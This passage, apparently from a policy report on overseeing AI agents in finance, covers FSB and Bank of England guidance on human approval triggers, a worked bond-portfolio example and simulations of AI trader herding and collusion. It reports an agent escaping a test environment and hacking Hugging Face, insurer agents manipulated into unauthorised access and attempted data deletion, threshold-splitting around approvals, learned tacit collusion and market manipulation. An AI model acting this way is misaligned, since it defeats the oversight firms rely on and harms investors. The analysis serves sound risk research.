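| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within set restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

A firm can appear in more than one row. About 100 firms completed the full survey, so the last row represents about two of them, and all the answers were self-reported. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* article. It also reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

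Firms therefore still normally require human approval for important decisions, and the debate about replacing it mostly concerns the next few years. But nearly half the firms already have agents that act within limits, and for those agents the quality of the limits matters more than that of human review.

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, has grown more concerned during 2026. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports little evidence that firms used advanced AI for core decisions such as lending or trading. Firms thought such systems too unpredictable to be worth the risk. The committee did not expect this caution to last and warned that a firm deciding whether to use an agent may ignore costs that fall on others, such as more payment fraud or sharper market moves. No senior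 manager's statement of responsibilities covers those costs.

By November the committee was writing in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) about recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control agents, singly and in groups. It still considered the use of agents in systemically important work limited, as Business Quarter reports, but wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. It also warned that agents could speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments even if every one of them worked as intended. It found that accountability, liability and compensation remained unsettled for automated transactions that go wrong. Some banks have responded by restricting access to customers' accounts by other companies' agents. A ban keeps responsibility clear, but customers lose a service that might have found them a better savings rate.

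### Suppliers that no bank controls

The survey also found that third parties provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Three suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Only 24% of firms said they knew these outside systems well, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, according to 凤凰网. Given Abarca's fine, senior managers at those firms should be concerned about relying on these assurances.

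Consortium members said in February that suppliers sometimes change their models at short notice and that firms have limited control over this. A manager can reduce the risk, for example by testing each new version and writing notice periods into contracts, but a bank has little leverage over a supplier with thousands of other customers. At the Bank's earlier discussions, some participants expected switching suppliers to get harder as agents spread through a firm's core processes.

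Even if every bank plans well, the plans may fail when all the banks use them at once. Suppose ten banks each send 1,000 requests a second to supplier A, and each has a tested plan to move to supplier B if A fails. B has spare capacity for 3,000 requests a second. Any one bank's test would succeed, and each manager could show that they had taken reasonable steps. But if A fails and all ten banks move at once, B can serve only three of them. The managers could not see this from inside their own banks, because it depends on what the other nine have planned.

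A slower failure might be even harder to spot. An update could make a widely used model slightly too generous to one kind of borrower, and each bank would see only a small rise in bad loans, well within its normal range. The consortium's group on contagion noted in June that such errors may become apparent only when someone compares firms. A regulator could do this if it had the data. Members suggested that firms report AI incidents in a standard form and voluntarily share some of their systems' output.

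The UK has a law covering suppliers shared by financial firms. Since 2023 the Treasury has been able to designate a company as a critical third party if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The regulators published detailed rules in November 2024. A designated supplier must manage risks to the services it provides to financial firms, test its ability to recover, and report serious incidents. The regulators can demand information from it, order it to make changes, censure it publicly and, as a last resort, bar it from supplying financial firms.

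The Treasury had not designated anyone when Breeden wrote to the Treasury Committee on 1 April 2026. The committee had asked why designation was taking so long and wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of the year. Breeden replied that preparations were advancing and officials were gathering evidence, but gave no date for the first designation. Breeden added that an AI supplier could qualify if its failure would endanger financial stability.

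Designation would let regulators ask supplier B how many banks plan to move to it in an emergency, which no bank's manager can find out. Designation would not bring the supplier's executives into the senior managers regime, and each bank would remain responsible for its own use of the service. The strongest penalty, barring a supplier, is also hard to use, because barring one on which 40 banks depended would cause much the same disruption as the failure regulators were trying to prevent. They would probably have to rely on orders to fix specific faults.

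## The Financial Stability Board's 2026 guidance on human oversight

UK rules identify the manager who is accountable for an AI agent, but they do not specify when the agent must stop and ask a person. On 15 October 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), whose members include the UK authorities, advised financial firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for these pauses. The advice is voluntary. Each firm still has to choose its own thresholds and decide what its agent does if nobody responds.

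### Twelve voluntary practices

The guidance contains 12 practices, which DIGIT lists. Four concern the firm as a whole:

1. The board and senior management set the direction for AI and oversee it.
2. The firm defines who is responsible for what.
3. It includes AI in its risk management and records where it uses AI.
4. It updates its skills and controls as the technology changes.

The other eight concern each use of AI, from the first plan to retirement:

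5. Assess how important and how risky the use is.
6. Choose a model that suits the task.
7. Keep the data accurate, complete and secure.
8. Understand how the model reaches its outputs, or add controls where nobody can.
9. Test and monitor its performance.
10. Provide human oversight that suits the risk.
11. Protect the system against cyberattacks.
12. Manage the risks of relying on outside suppliers.

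In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) called the practices a "menu". A small insurer with one chatbot can use the few that apply to it, while a large bank may need them all. Following them does not exempt a firm from national law. Orrick notes that the FSB did not write the practices for the risks of frontier models, although some of them would help.

Although the practices are optional, Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) expects them to influence supervision and advises firms to compare their own governance with them. This influence seems likely because the FSB's members include the central banks and regulators that supervise these firms. An examiner can't penalise a bank for not adopting the practices, but can ask what the bank does instead. The effect will probably be weakest in the United States, where examiners aren't allowed to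 criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance.

### Responsibility, explanation and testing

The draft keeps the usual division of work between business units, independent risk staff and internal auditors. The people who monitor a system after launch should not be the ones who designed it. The firm records who is accountable for each use, but the draft does not specify how senior that person should be.

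Some banks keep a record for each agent as well as for each use. The agent's record lists the tools it can reach, its known risks and what it may do. A few banks "certify" an agent for use within set boundaries and then reuse it in several places. This saves work, but an agent that was safe with one set of tools may not be safe with another.

The Financial Stability Board distinguishes explaining a model's general behaviour from explaining a single result. A lender might know that missed payments and income drive most of its model's scores without knowing why the model refused one applicant. With an agent, the firm also needs to trace the steps that led to the result. The draft suggests logging the agent's actions and, for generative AI, its written reasoning. The action log is better evidence than the written reasoning because it records which data the agent opened and which orders it sent.

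If a firm can't explain a model well enough, the firm can limit what the model may do, compare it with a second model, test it on extreme inputs or have people check more of its output. Supervisors may eventually be able to examine models for themselves. Project Noor, run by an innovation centre of the Bank for International Settlements with authorities in Hong Kong, the UK and Saudi Arabia, is building tools that show which factors influenced a model's decision.

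The draft says firms should preferably decide what counts as acceptable performance before they see any results. Otherwise, a team that has spent a year on a model and finds it 92% accurate can easily persuade itself that 92% is enough. Such thresholds are harder to write for agents. A tester can compare a credit model's forecasts with what borrowers repaid, but an agent's result is not enough to judge it by, because it may have reached its goal by unacceptable means. It could, for example, bring a bond portfolio back to its target by buying a rarely traded bond that the client would struggle to sell later. The draft calls the assessment of agents "a live area of research".

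### Choosing a form of oversight

The draft asks firms to choose a form of oversight according to a system's importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. Its examples cover a wide range:

| Use | What people do |
|---|---|
| Health insurance claims | Approve every decision, because accuracy matters more than speed |
| Chatbots | Take over when a customer is frustrated or there are more requests than the AI can handle |
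| Highly autonomous agents | Set the limits and manage the overall effect |
| Trading algorithms | Shut them down when necessary |
| Loan refusals | Hear appeals from customers |
| Large numbers of AI systems | Respond to alerts from other AI that monitors them |

The last arrangement, which the draft calls "AI-in-the-loop", may become hard to avoid as firms add agents. Its value depends on how different the monitor is from the system it checks. If an agent makes 100 mistakes and an unrelated monitor catches 90% of them, 10 get through. A monitor built on the same language model as the agent may misread the same documents and miss many more.

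A firm can combine these forms and move between them. An agent might work within limits while its results are good, then need approval for everything once its error rate passes a threshold. The Bank of England's Sarah Breeden doubts that people can stay in the loop for everything an agent does, and the draft does not recommend it. It suggests approval for risky actions and for steps outside the agent's original task, and approval by one or two people for payments and trades above a certain value.

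Approval is useful only if the approver might refuse. The draft's test is whether people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Knight's technicians had no clear authority to disconnect the router. Citigroup's trader had the authority to cancel the basket but was unlikely to find the important warning among 711. The staff who approved JPMorgan's new VaR model had little incentive to resist an office pressing them for a decision.

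The draft also tells firms to investigate when reviewers approve every recommendation an agent makes. The number of consecutive approvals that should worry a firm depends on how often the agent is wrong. If 2% of its recommendations are bad, the chance that 50 in a row are all good is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so 50 straight approvals are little evidence of a problem. For 200 in a row, the chance is under 2%, so a reviewer who approved them all has almost certainly missed something. If reviewers instead keep overriding the agent, it may be pursuing the wrong goal.

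### What changed between June and October

The final text is stricter about AI agents, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

| | June draft | October text |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Examples of actions that might need it | Firms should set clear triggers based on risk |
| Higher-risk uses | Oversight in proportion to risk | More intensive human oversight |
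| How to think of agents | As "synthetic employees" | As systems that do not reason like people |

The first change builds on the draft, which already mentioned checkpoints and value limits, but only as items on a long list of steps that firms might take. A firm that follows the final text has to write down its triggers before the agent starts work, so an auditor can later check whether the agent asked when it should have.

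The FSB attributed the stricter advice to comments on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks that agents bring. In July, an OpenAI agent had also escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to DIGIT, the final report describes a milder case at a large life insurer. During tests, people could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files. The insurer found these problems before deploying the agents, which is a good argument for testing agents against deliberate manipulation.

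The draft had suggested adapting a firm's human resources controls to agents "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees". This made some sense, because firms know how to give a new employee an identity, a manager, limited access and a trial period, and most of those controls suit an agent too.

Agents differ from employees in judgement and in how they can be held to blame. A junior trader told to "get this done today" understands that breaking the law is not an option, but an agent may not. The final text warns that agents do not think as people do and may interpret their goals "in unexpected ways". A good record is also less reassuring in an agent than in a person, because the agent may fail suddenly on a case that looks easy to people. An employee can lose a bonus or a career, but penalties have no effect on software. A firm that thinks of an agent as a member of staff may start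 to blame the agent for failures, leaving nobody accountable.

### What the industry asked for

The consultation ran from 10 June to 22 July. FSB (2026) lists respondents including the American Bankers Association, the Association of German Banks, the AI Standards Lab and a company that insures AI risks.

The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other firms in capital markets, replied on 21 July. GFMA (2026) wanted the text to be based on principles, proportionate to risk and neutral between technologies. It also did not want supervisors to treat the practices or case studies as requirements.

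GFMA got most of what it asked for. The final practices are not binding, and firms can adapt them to their size and complexity. The case studies stayed, however, and GFMA's worry about them is reasonable. The draft describes large banks that track every use of AI with dedicated software, and others with less AI that use spreadsheets. If a supervisor treated the large banks' approach as the minimum, a bank with five simple models would have to buy software it doesn't need.

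The final text did not adopt GFMA's position that all technologies should be treated alike, since its main additions concern agents. That position has some merit, because a program with fixed rules that can send a $50 million order needs a limit as much as an agent does, as Knight's router showed. The US examiners' framework from November also ranks systems by what they can do. But an agent chooses its own steps, so a firm can't list everything it might do in advance, as it could by reading a fixed program. That is a good reason to attach triggers to the actions themselves, such as spending money or deleting files, however the agent arrives at them.

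### Singapore and the securities regulators

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, contributed to the FSB's text, and Ho Hern Shin, a senior MAS official, led the FSB group that worked on AI. In November 2025, MAS had proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. Under them, a firm rates each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. An agent that trades alone scores higher on reliance than one that only drafts trades for a person to approve, so human approval lowers the rating.

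MAS guidelines have more force than the FSB's practices. Breaching a guideline is not an offence, but MAS considers how well a firm follows its guidelines when it assesses the firm's risk. A firm in Singapore with no approval triggers might therefore face closer supervision. The FSB notes that MAS also convened a group of banks, insurers and technology companies, which produced a toolkit on AI risk in March 2026.

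The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of market regulators, has been more specific about who should approve AI systems. Its 2021 guidance on AI at brokers and asset managers recommended that firms designate a suitably senior person to approve a system's first use and any substantial update. It also recommended testing each system in a separate environment, under normal and stressed conditions, before it goes live. In May 2026 IOSCO followed this guidance with a toolkit for supervisors, which GFMA cites in its response to the FSB.

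An asset manager could combine all three approaches. A senior person would approve the agent's launch, as IOSCO recommends. A rating like Singapore's would determine how strict the controls are, and the FSB's triggers would apply to individual trades.

### An agent that rebalances a bond portfolio

Suppose an asset manager runs a $2 billion bond portfolio for a pension fund that wants the portfolio's duration to be six years. Duration measures sensitivity to interest rates, and a portfolio with a duration of six years loses about 6% of its value if yields rise by one percentage point. Duration drifts as bonds age and prices change, so an AI agent corrects it by swapping some bonds for others.

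The size of a swap depends on the gap. If duration has slipped to 5.8 years and the agent sells bonds with a duration of two years to buy bonds with a duration of eight, it has to move 0.2 ÷ 6 of the portfolio, which is 3.3%, or $67 million. Closing a gap of 0.03 years means moving only $10 million.

The firm starts with limits that the agent cannot exceed, even with approval. Ordinary software outside the AI model enforces them:

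- The agent may trade only bonds on an approved list, and may not borrow or use derivatives.
- Duration must stay between 5.5 and 6.5 years.
- Swaps may not exceed $100 million a day.
- No trade may exceed a tenth of a bond's usual daily volume.

Within those limits, the triggers decide who has to approve a swap:

| Situation | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million, with the day's total no more than $30 million | Nobody |
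| Above $10 million, or the day's total would pass $30 million | The portfolio manager |
| Above $50 million | The portfolio manager and a risk officer |
| First purchase of a company's bonds | The portfolio manager |
| Yields have moved more than 0.25 points since the last close | The portfolio manager, whatever the size |

The $67 million swap therefore needs two people. Without the trigger on the daily total, the agent could avoid them by splitting the swap into seven pieces of $9.6 million. An agent with instructions to restore the duration quickly might split the swap without intending to evade the rule, because small swaps go through faster. With the trigger, three pieces go through and the fourth needs approval. The firm would also want a trigger on the weekly total, or the agent could spread the pieces over three days.

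The firm has to decide how low to set the first threshold. Suppose the agent proposes 100 swaps a month, of which four exceed $10 million and 40 exceed $1 million, and a proper check takes 15 minutes. Checking would take the portfolio manager one hour a month with a $10 million threshold and ten hours with a $1 million threshold. The firm could spare the time for either, but most of the 36 extra swaps would be routine, and a manager who approves dozens of routine swaps may pay less attention to the next large one. In the lending experiments, reviewers helped most when they had information the model lacked, which suggests a further reason to be selective. Here, the portfolio manager might know that the client plans to withdraw money next week.

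Several people answer for different parts. The head of bond investment approves the agent's launch, sets its limits and answers for the swaps that nobody reviews. Anyone who approves a swap answers for that decision. A risk officer who had no part in building the agent monitors it and can halt it. The firm answers to the pension fund for all of it, including faults in a model it bought from a supplier.

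#### When nobody responds

The draft's advice on agents has no default for a request that goes unanswered, so the firm has to choose one. For an ordinary rebalancing, the best default is not to trade. Suppose yields fall by 0.1 points while the $67 million swap waits. The portfolio gains about 0.02%, or $400,000, less than it would at the target duration, because its duration is 0.2 years too short. If yields rise by the same amount, it loses $400,000 less. So the delay adds some risk but no expected loss. If the agent had misread the data and the swap went in the wrong direction, trading without approval would double the gap to 0.4 years, and the firm would pay both to make the trade and to reverse it.

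The request could pass to a deputy after 15 minutes and to an on-call risk officer after 30. It lapses after an hour, and the agent must then calculate a new swap from current prices, so nobody approves an outdated one by mistake. If two requests lapse in a day, the agent loses its permission to trade and can only draft swaps until a person restores it. Two lapses suggest that nobody is really overseeing the agent, and its small automatic swaps depend on that oversight too.

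Some trades can't wait. If the client has asked for $40 million by tomorrow morning, the firm could miss the payment if the agent defaults to not trading. The head of bond investment could approve a fallback in advance for this case, under which the agent sells short-term government bonds in pieces of up to $10 million until it has raised the amount due. These bonds are easy to sell, and mistakes with them cost little to correct. The person who approved the fallback can still answer for the sale, even if they approved it weeks earlier.

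The trigger for large moves in yields is the hardest to judge, because other firms may choose the same one. A rise in yields shortens a portfolio's duration, so agents like this one buy longer bonds, which helps steady the price. A rise of just over 0.25 points might shorten the duration by about 0.03 years and lead to a $10 million swap. If 20 asset managers have similar portfolios and the same trigger, $200 million of purchases stop at once and wait for 20 busy portfolio managers. The firms could exempt small purchases of longer bonds when yields rise. But a sudden jump in yields may also come from a faulty price feed, like the one that misled Citigroup's trader, and then 20 agents would buy based on false prices with nobody checking.

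## Simulated markets of AI traders

A firm's AI agent can follow all its limits and still add to a crisis if other firms' agents make the same trades at the same time. Researchers study these joint effects by letting AI systems trade in simulated markets. In one experiment, language models followed the crowd less than finance professionals did, but in another they mispriced an asset together when they all read the same false commentary. Simpler programs learned to earn cartel-like profits without communicating. Nobody has yet measured these effects in a live market, and the law offers no clear way to penalise anyone for them.

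### How well-run firms can destabilise a market

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes several ways firms can do harm together even when each manages its own risks well. For example, if many lenders build their models on the same open-source component or dataset, an error in it leads all of them to misprice credit in the same direction.

Suppose 20 banks use the same component, which puts some borrowers' yearly chance of default at 2% when it is really 4%. A bank with £500 million in loans to these borrowers expects to lose £10 million a year but loses £20 million, assuming it recovers nothing from defaulters. Any of the banks can absorb that. But once they discover the error, all 20 lend less to the same borrowers, who then can't refinance elsewhere, and more of them default. The Bank compares this danger to the 2008 crisis, when lenders collectively mispriced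 risk, which helped fuel a debt bubble.

Shared models and data encourage herding, which can also arise when separate models converge on similar designs. Borrowing makes herding more dangerous. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of bonds, bought with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of borrowed money, and its lenders won't let its holdings exceed ten times its own money. If bond prices fall by 1%, the bonds are worth $99 million and the fund's own money shrinks to $9 million. It can now hold only $90 million of bonds, so it has to sell $9 million. The market can easily absorb one sale like this, but if funds in the same position own half the market, they all have to sell about 9% of their bonds at once, and the price falls again.

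The Bank also says a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to cause it. But the Bank thinks AI could help firms manage risk well enough that fewer have to sell in a hurry.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, give two more reasons for concern. First, investors rush into the safest assets in a crisis, and AI can do this much faster than people, which leaves the authorities less time to respond. Second, the shortage of past crises to learn from limits AI models as much as it limits supervisors. A typical developed country has a systemic crisis in about one year out of 43, so 20 years of its data contain less than half a crisis year on average. The authorities would probably prevent a crisis they could foresee, so the next one is likely to involve something that neither they nor the models have prepared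 for.

Like AI, people have little experience of crises. But Danielsson and Uthemann argue that firms and authorities come to trust AI on tasks with plenty of data, then rely on it for tasks with very little. They base this argument on how AI and financial systems work, and do not measure the size of the effect. Simulations can test parts of the argument.

### Programs that learn to hold back

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether trading programs can learn to collude without being told to. They use "collusion" to mean that traders hold back from competing and so earn more than competition would allow.

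A small example shows the temptation. Two traders know that an asset priced at $100 is worth $112. Each unit either of them buys raises the price for both by $1.

| What they do | Units bought | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 each | $108 | $16 each |
| Both hold back | 3 each | $106 | $18 each |
| One holds back, the other does not | 3 and 4.5 | $107.50 | $13.50 and $20.25 |

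Both traders do better when they both hold back, but each can do even better if only the other holds back. Human cartels therefore usually need an agreement and a way to punish members who break it. Everyone else loses when the two traders hold back, because people who sell to them get $106 instead of $108 and the price is a less accurate guide to the asset's value.

Dou and colleagues gave the traders' role to Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error. Two programs chose among 15 order sizes in a market that also contained people trading at random and investors who ignored the latest news. Each program kept a score for every order size in every situation it could recognise. After each round it updated the score of the order it had just used:

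new score = (1 − *α*) × old score + *α* × (profit + *ρ* × best score in the new situation)

Here *α* was 0.01, so the latest result counted for 1% of the new score, and *ρ* was 0.95, so future profits counted almost as much as present ones. The programs often picked orders at random at first, but did so less as they learned. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions and let each continue until neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds.

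The programs could not communicate, and each pursued only its own profit. When there was little random trading, they still earned about 10% more than competing traders would have. That was about three-quarters of the extra profit available to a perfect cartel, or roughly $17.50 each in the example above.

The programs managed this by watching the price. In a quiet market, an unusually large price move means the other program has probably traded heavily. The programs learned to hold back while price moves stayed moderate, and to trade aggressively for about two rounds after a large one, which punished both. To check this, the researchers pushed the price with an outside order. A tiny push had no effect, while three larger pushes of different sizes led to similar bursts of heavy trading. When the researchers hid the previous round's price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared.

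With a lot of random trading, the price reveals little about what the other program did, so punishment can't work. The programs still held back from large orders, this time because of an error in how they learned. If random buyers add $10 to the price, a trader who bought four units is $40 worse off and one who bought three is $30 worse off, so large orders have more erratic results. A program that has bad luck with a large order gives it a low score and stops using it, so the score is never corrected. After good luck, it keeps using the order, and the score gradually returns to the right level. Over many rounds, the program therefore abandons large orders that would have earned more on average. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

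In an earlier draft, Dou and colleagues wrote that identical algorithms make both kinds of collusion easier but are not essential. They compare traders who rely on the same underlying models to shops that buy pricing software from one supplier, which coordinates their prices without the shops contacting each other.

The study proves that such collusion is possible but offers much less evidence of how common it would be. A market with only two informed traders is an extreme case, and the extra profit shrinks as their number grows. The programs also needed at least 20 million rounds to settle, in a market whose rules never changed. Real markets change sooner than that, although hedge funds often train trading programs in simulators before using them. A rival with a better algorithm could also take the profits that the colluders forgo. Dou and colleagues think firms would avoid doing so because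 competitors would then upgrade too, but trading firms have rarely given up an advantage for that reason.

### Language models in a classic herding experiment

Language models start with some information about markets because their training data includes a great deal of writing about investment. They might therefore also have picked up investors' bad habits. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested this at the Federal Reserve by repeating a 2009 experiment with 32 AI agents in place of the original 32 finance professionals. Each agent's decision was an average over four language models.

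The participants trade an asset that starts at a price of 50 and ends up worth either 0 or 100. Each receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time and sees what earlier traders did. Herding means ignoring the signal to follow the majority. In one version, everyone knows there is news about the asset. In the other, the market maker who sets the price is unsure whether there is any news, so the price adjusts slowly and following the crowd can be profitable.

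| | Professionals | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows there is news: followed own signal | 46% | 61% |
| Everyone knows there is news: herded | 5% | 0% |
| Market maker is unsure: followed own signal | 51% | 97% |
| Market maker is unsure: herded | 6% | 0% |

The remaining decisions included not trading and going against the majority.

The agents' apparent independence was partly a mistake. In one session, earlier traders had made four purchases and one sale, and the price was 62. A purchase by an informed trader suggests a good signal, and each good signal multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. Four purchases and one sale amount to a net three good signals. If the next trader's own signal is bad, two remain, giving odds of about 5.4 to 1 and an expected value of about 84 (83 after accounting for the few uninformed traders). The trader should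 therefore buy at 62 despite the bad signal. One of the language models considered only its own signal, valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell.

Firms would probably correct such a costly mistake. In results from June 2026, Hansen and Lee reported that agents with extra guidance on maximising profit herded in 47% of their decisions, and that herding was the profitable choice every time. A firm that improves its agents in this way may make them more likely to follow the market, even if each agent trades better.

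The agents were also less logical than they appear in the table. They followed their signals 99% of the time when the researchers used green for good news and red for bad, but 51% of the time when the researchers swapped the colours.

This experiment is good evidence about how some language models handle one kind of decision, but weaker evidence about markets, because the sessions lasted only eight rounds and the models now lag well behind the best. The models also differed too much for the average to describe them all. In the version where everyone knew there was news, one model followed its signal 98% of the time and another 37%. Traders can also act alike without imitating each other, because they have read the same thing.

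### A run on a fund

Imitation matters most when an investor loses by being last. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, put AI investors in a simulated fund with 50 shareholders, of whom 30 could withdraw early. Anyone who withdrew received 1. The fund had to sell assets at a discount to pay them, and those who stayed bore the cost. If *W* investors withdrew, each remaining investor received

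2*θ* × (50 − 1.25*W*) ÷ (50 − *W*)

where *θ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the fund's investments are doing. At *θ* = 0.6, an investor who stays gets 1.2 if nobody withdraws but only 0.79 if the other 29 do. The best choice depends on what the others choose, which is also why people run on banks.

Q-learning investors coordinated closely, tending to withdraw from the fund or stay in it together. When the fund could also default and pay nothing, they withdrew too often, even where staying paid more on average. The cause resembles the learning error in the collusion study. An investor that suffers a default starts withdrawing instead, so it has few chances to learn that staying usually pays.

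The language-model investors were all copies of one model, DeepSeek's R1, with the same instructions. They calculated the average return and did not overreact to the risk of default. In the middle range, where the right choice depended on the others, they formed different beliefs about what the others would do, and only some withdrew. Giving each investor slightly different private information about the fund made their decisions more consistent.

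A shared model does not always lead to herding, even when every copy sees the same facts. This is somewhat reassuring, but disagreement among the copies would make a run harder for regulators to predict. The experiment used one language model and a single decision at a time, with no news and no chance to react to withdrawals as they happened.

### When language models trade with each other

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked whether more capable models behave more alike. They gave seven language models 64 market situations and recorded how much each would buy or sell. They then removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between the asset's price and its value, and compared the rest. Pairs of more capable models were more alike in this remaining behaviour. Coming from the same company made no significant difference.

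This matters because independent errors cancel out in a crowd and shared ones do not. If each model's leftover behaviour has variance *σ*² and the average correlation between models is *ρ*, the variance of the average across *N* models is

*ρσ*² + (1 − *ρ*)*σ*² ÷ *N*

Only the second part shrinks as *N* grows. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The variance would fall to about 0.016 with two models, 0.011 with eight, and only 0.010 with a thousand.

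The evidence is less solid than the formula because the 21 pairs are not independent observations. They come from seven models, each of which appears in six pairs. The leftover behaviour isn't necessarily wrong, since it may include sensible responses to a trend or to analysts' views.

Ross and colleagues then ran a market in which the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. With accurate information, prices stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced random traders, because the models agreed on the right answer. In another version, every agent read eight comments each round claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30% too high. The average pricing error was five to seven times as large with only language models trading as with only random traders.

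That version is close to a worst case, because the comments were unanimous, every agent saw them in every round, and they told the agents to trade on the lower figure. Real investors read different sources, and some would check what they read. But the result does show that a market of good analysts can perform worse than a market of coin-tossers if someone misleads all the analysts in the same way.

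In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) recorded how three language models would manage a holding of one share in various conditions, and used the answers to control hundreds of simulated agents. In one test, they simulated a crash modelled on the one in 2010. A large sell order alone took the price down 9.2% before it recovered. With 400 agents based on a DeepSeek model, which sold as the price fell, the drop was 17.3%. With a Gemini model, it was 10.8%. Agents based on an OpenAI model did not trade on price changes alone and added nothing to the fall.

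Changes to the DeepSeek version of the market had large effects:

| Market with 400 agents | Largest fall |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek agents that decide every four minutes | 17.3% |
| The same agents deciding every minute | 35.9% |
| Five types of investor, such as savers and day traders | 14.1% |
| The three models mixed | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek agents and the price bands that US exchanges use | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek agents with an automatic order freeze and loss limits | 9.2% |

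The second row supports Danielsson and Uthemann's concern about speed. Faster agents sold again before other investors had time to buy what the agents had already sold.

False news was more dangerous than a falling price. One fake headline led to a crash in every run with 400 agents, whether they all used the same one of three models or a mix. Each agent sold everything it had in one order, and all the orders arrived within four minutes. When agents decided at different intervals of between one and ten minutes, 400 of them caused a crash in only 13% of runs, though 600 still did so in 97%.

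These numbers describe a thinly traded share, where selling $12 million over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. In a market five times as deep, it took about 1,500 agents for the headline to cause a crash nearly every time. That is about 1% of the AI trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to hold the same share and react the same way. The simulation contains investors who know the share's true value and always buy when it is cheap, so its crashes end sooner than some real ones would.

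### Would real firms behave so alike?

Sceptics can point out that most of these simulations leave out the differences between firms. A pension fund with payments due in 30 years can buy when prices fall, while a hedge fund that has borrowed heavily may have to sell. Firms also give their models different data and instructions. The Bank of England accepts that AI could reduce correlation by letting investment managers offer clients more customised products.

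Some of the results support the sceptics. Copies of a single model disagreed about whether to leave a fund, and Hansen and Lee's agents did not herd until they received further guidance. In Wang and Saxena's simulated crash, 400 DeepSeek agents added 8.1 percentage points to the fall, and mixing three models cut that addition by more than half.

Variety among agents can also deepen a crash, depending on which investing styles it adds. OpenAI's model did not deepen the crash when all its agents had the same instructions. When Wang and Saxena gave the agents five different investing styles, some became momentum traders, who sell because a price is falling, and the drop grew from 9.2% to 12.7%. Different mandates may also matter less in a real emergency, because two funds with different strategies will both sell if the same lender demands its money back.

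Differences between firms probably prevent much herding on ordinary days. They help least when one piece of news dominates or when one constraint, such as a limit on borrowing, affects everybody. No one knows how often that happens with AI traders. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on language-model traders, found no study that records coordination between firms in a live market.

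One long-established way to measure herding is to compare the share of fund managers buying a stock with the share expected if they decided independently. If half of managers' trades are normally purchases but 70% of those trading a particular stock are buying it, the excess is 20 percentage points, minus whatever chance would explain. A regulator could calculate this for AI agents if firms recorded which model generated each trade.

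Central banks are building a simulation of their own. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced *Project Logos* (2026), a joint project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It will compare portfolio managers based on language models with others that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to see how the agents interpret information, divide money between investments and respond to constraints, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. According to a BIS poster, they also plan to study what happens under stress and try out interventions. The planned outputs are a working prototype and a report.

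Logos could help settle the argument about variety if it changes one feature at a time, for example by giving the same model different mandates and then giving different models the same mandate. It can't show how many real firms have made each choice, so supervisors would have to ask the firms.

### Who answers for collusion that nobody intended

Suppose two hedge funds each run a learning program, and the programs earn $17.50 on trades that would earn $16 under competition. Neither fund knows what the other is using. Other investors get worse prices, and someone at each fund has to explain why.

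One possible answer is that nothing improper happened. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and Dou, Goldstein and Ji themselves report no agreement, communication or intent. Brown has a point about the word, but investors lose the same amount of money whatever the behaviour is called. The law is mostly consistent with Brown's definition. Dou and colleagues note that competition authorities look for communication or evidence of shared intent, so existing enforcement largely misses this behaviour.

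Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and H. Siegfried Stiehl argue in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021) that opaque, self-learning trading programs undermine market abuse laws that rely on tests such as intent and causation. The funds' developers told their programs to make money, not to collude, and a program has no intentions that a court could examine. Causation is also hard to establish, because neither program could have kept prices down alone.

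The same difficulty arises with manipulation. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment in which a trading program controlled what a language model posted on a simulated social network. The program learned to mislead another trader that followed the network's mood, and raised its own profit by about 50%. A person who did this on purpose would be an obvious target for prosecution.

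#### Liability for carelessness

Under fault-based liability, a fund pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Courts are familiar with this standard, and it spares careful firms. The UK's senior managers regime applies a similar test to individuals.

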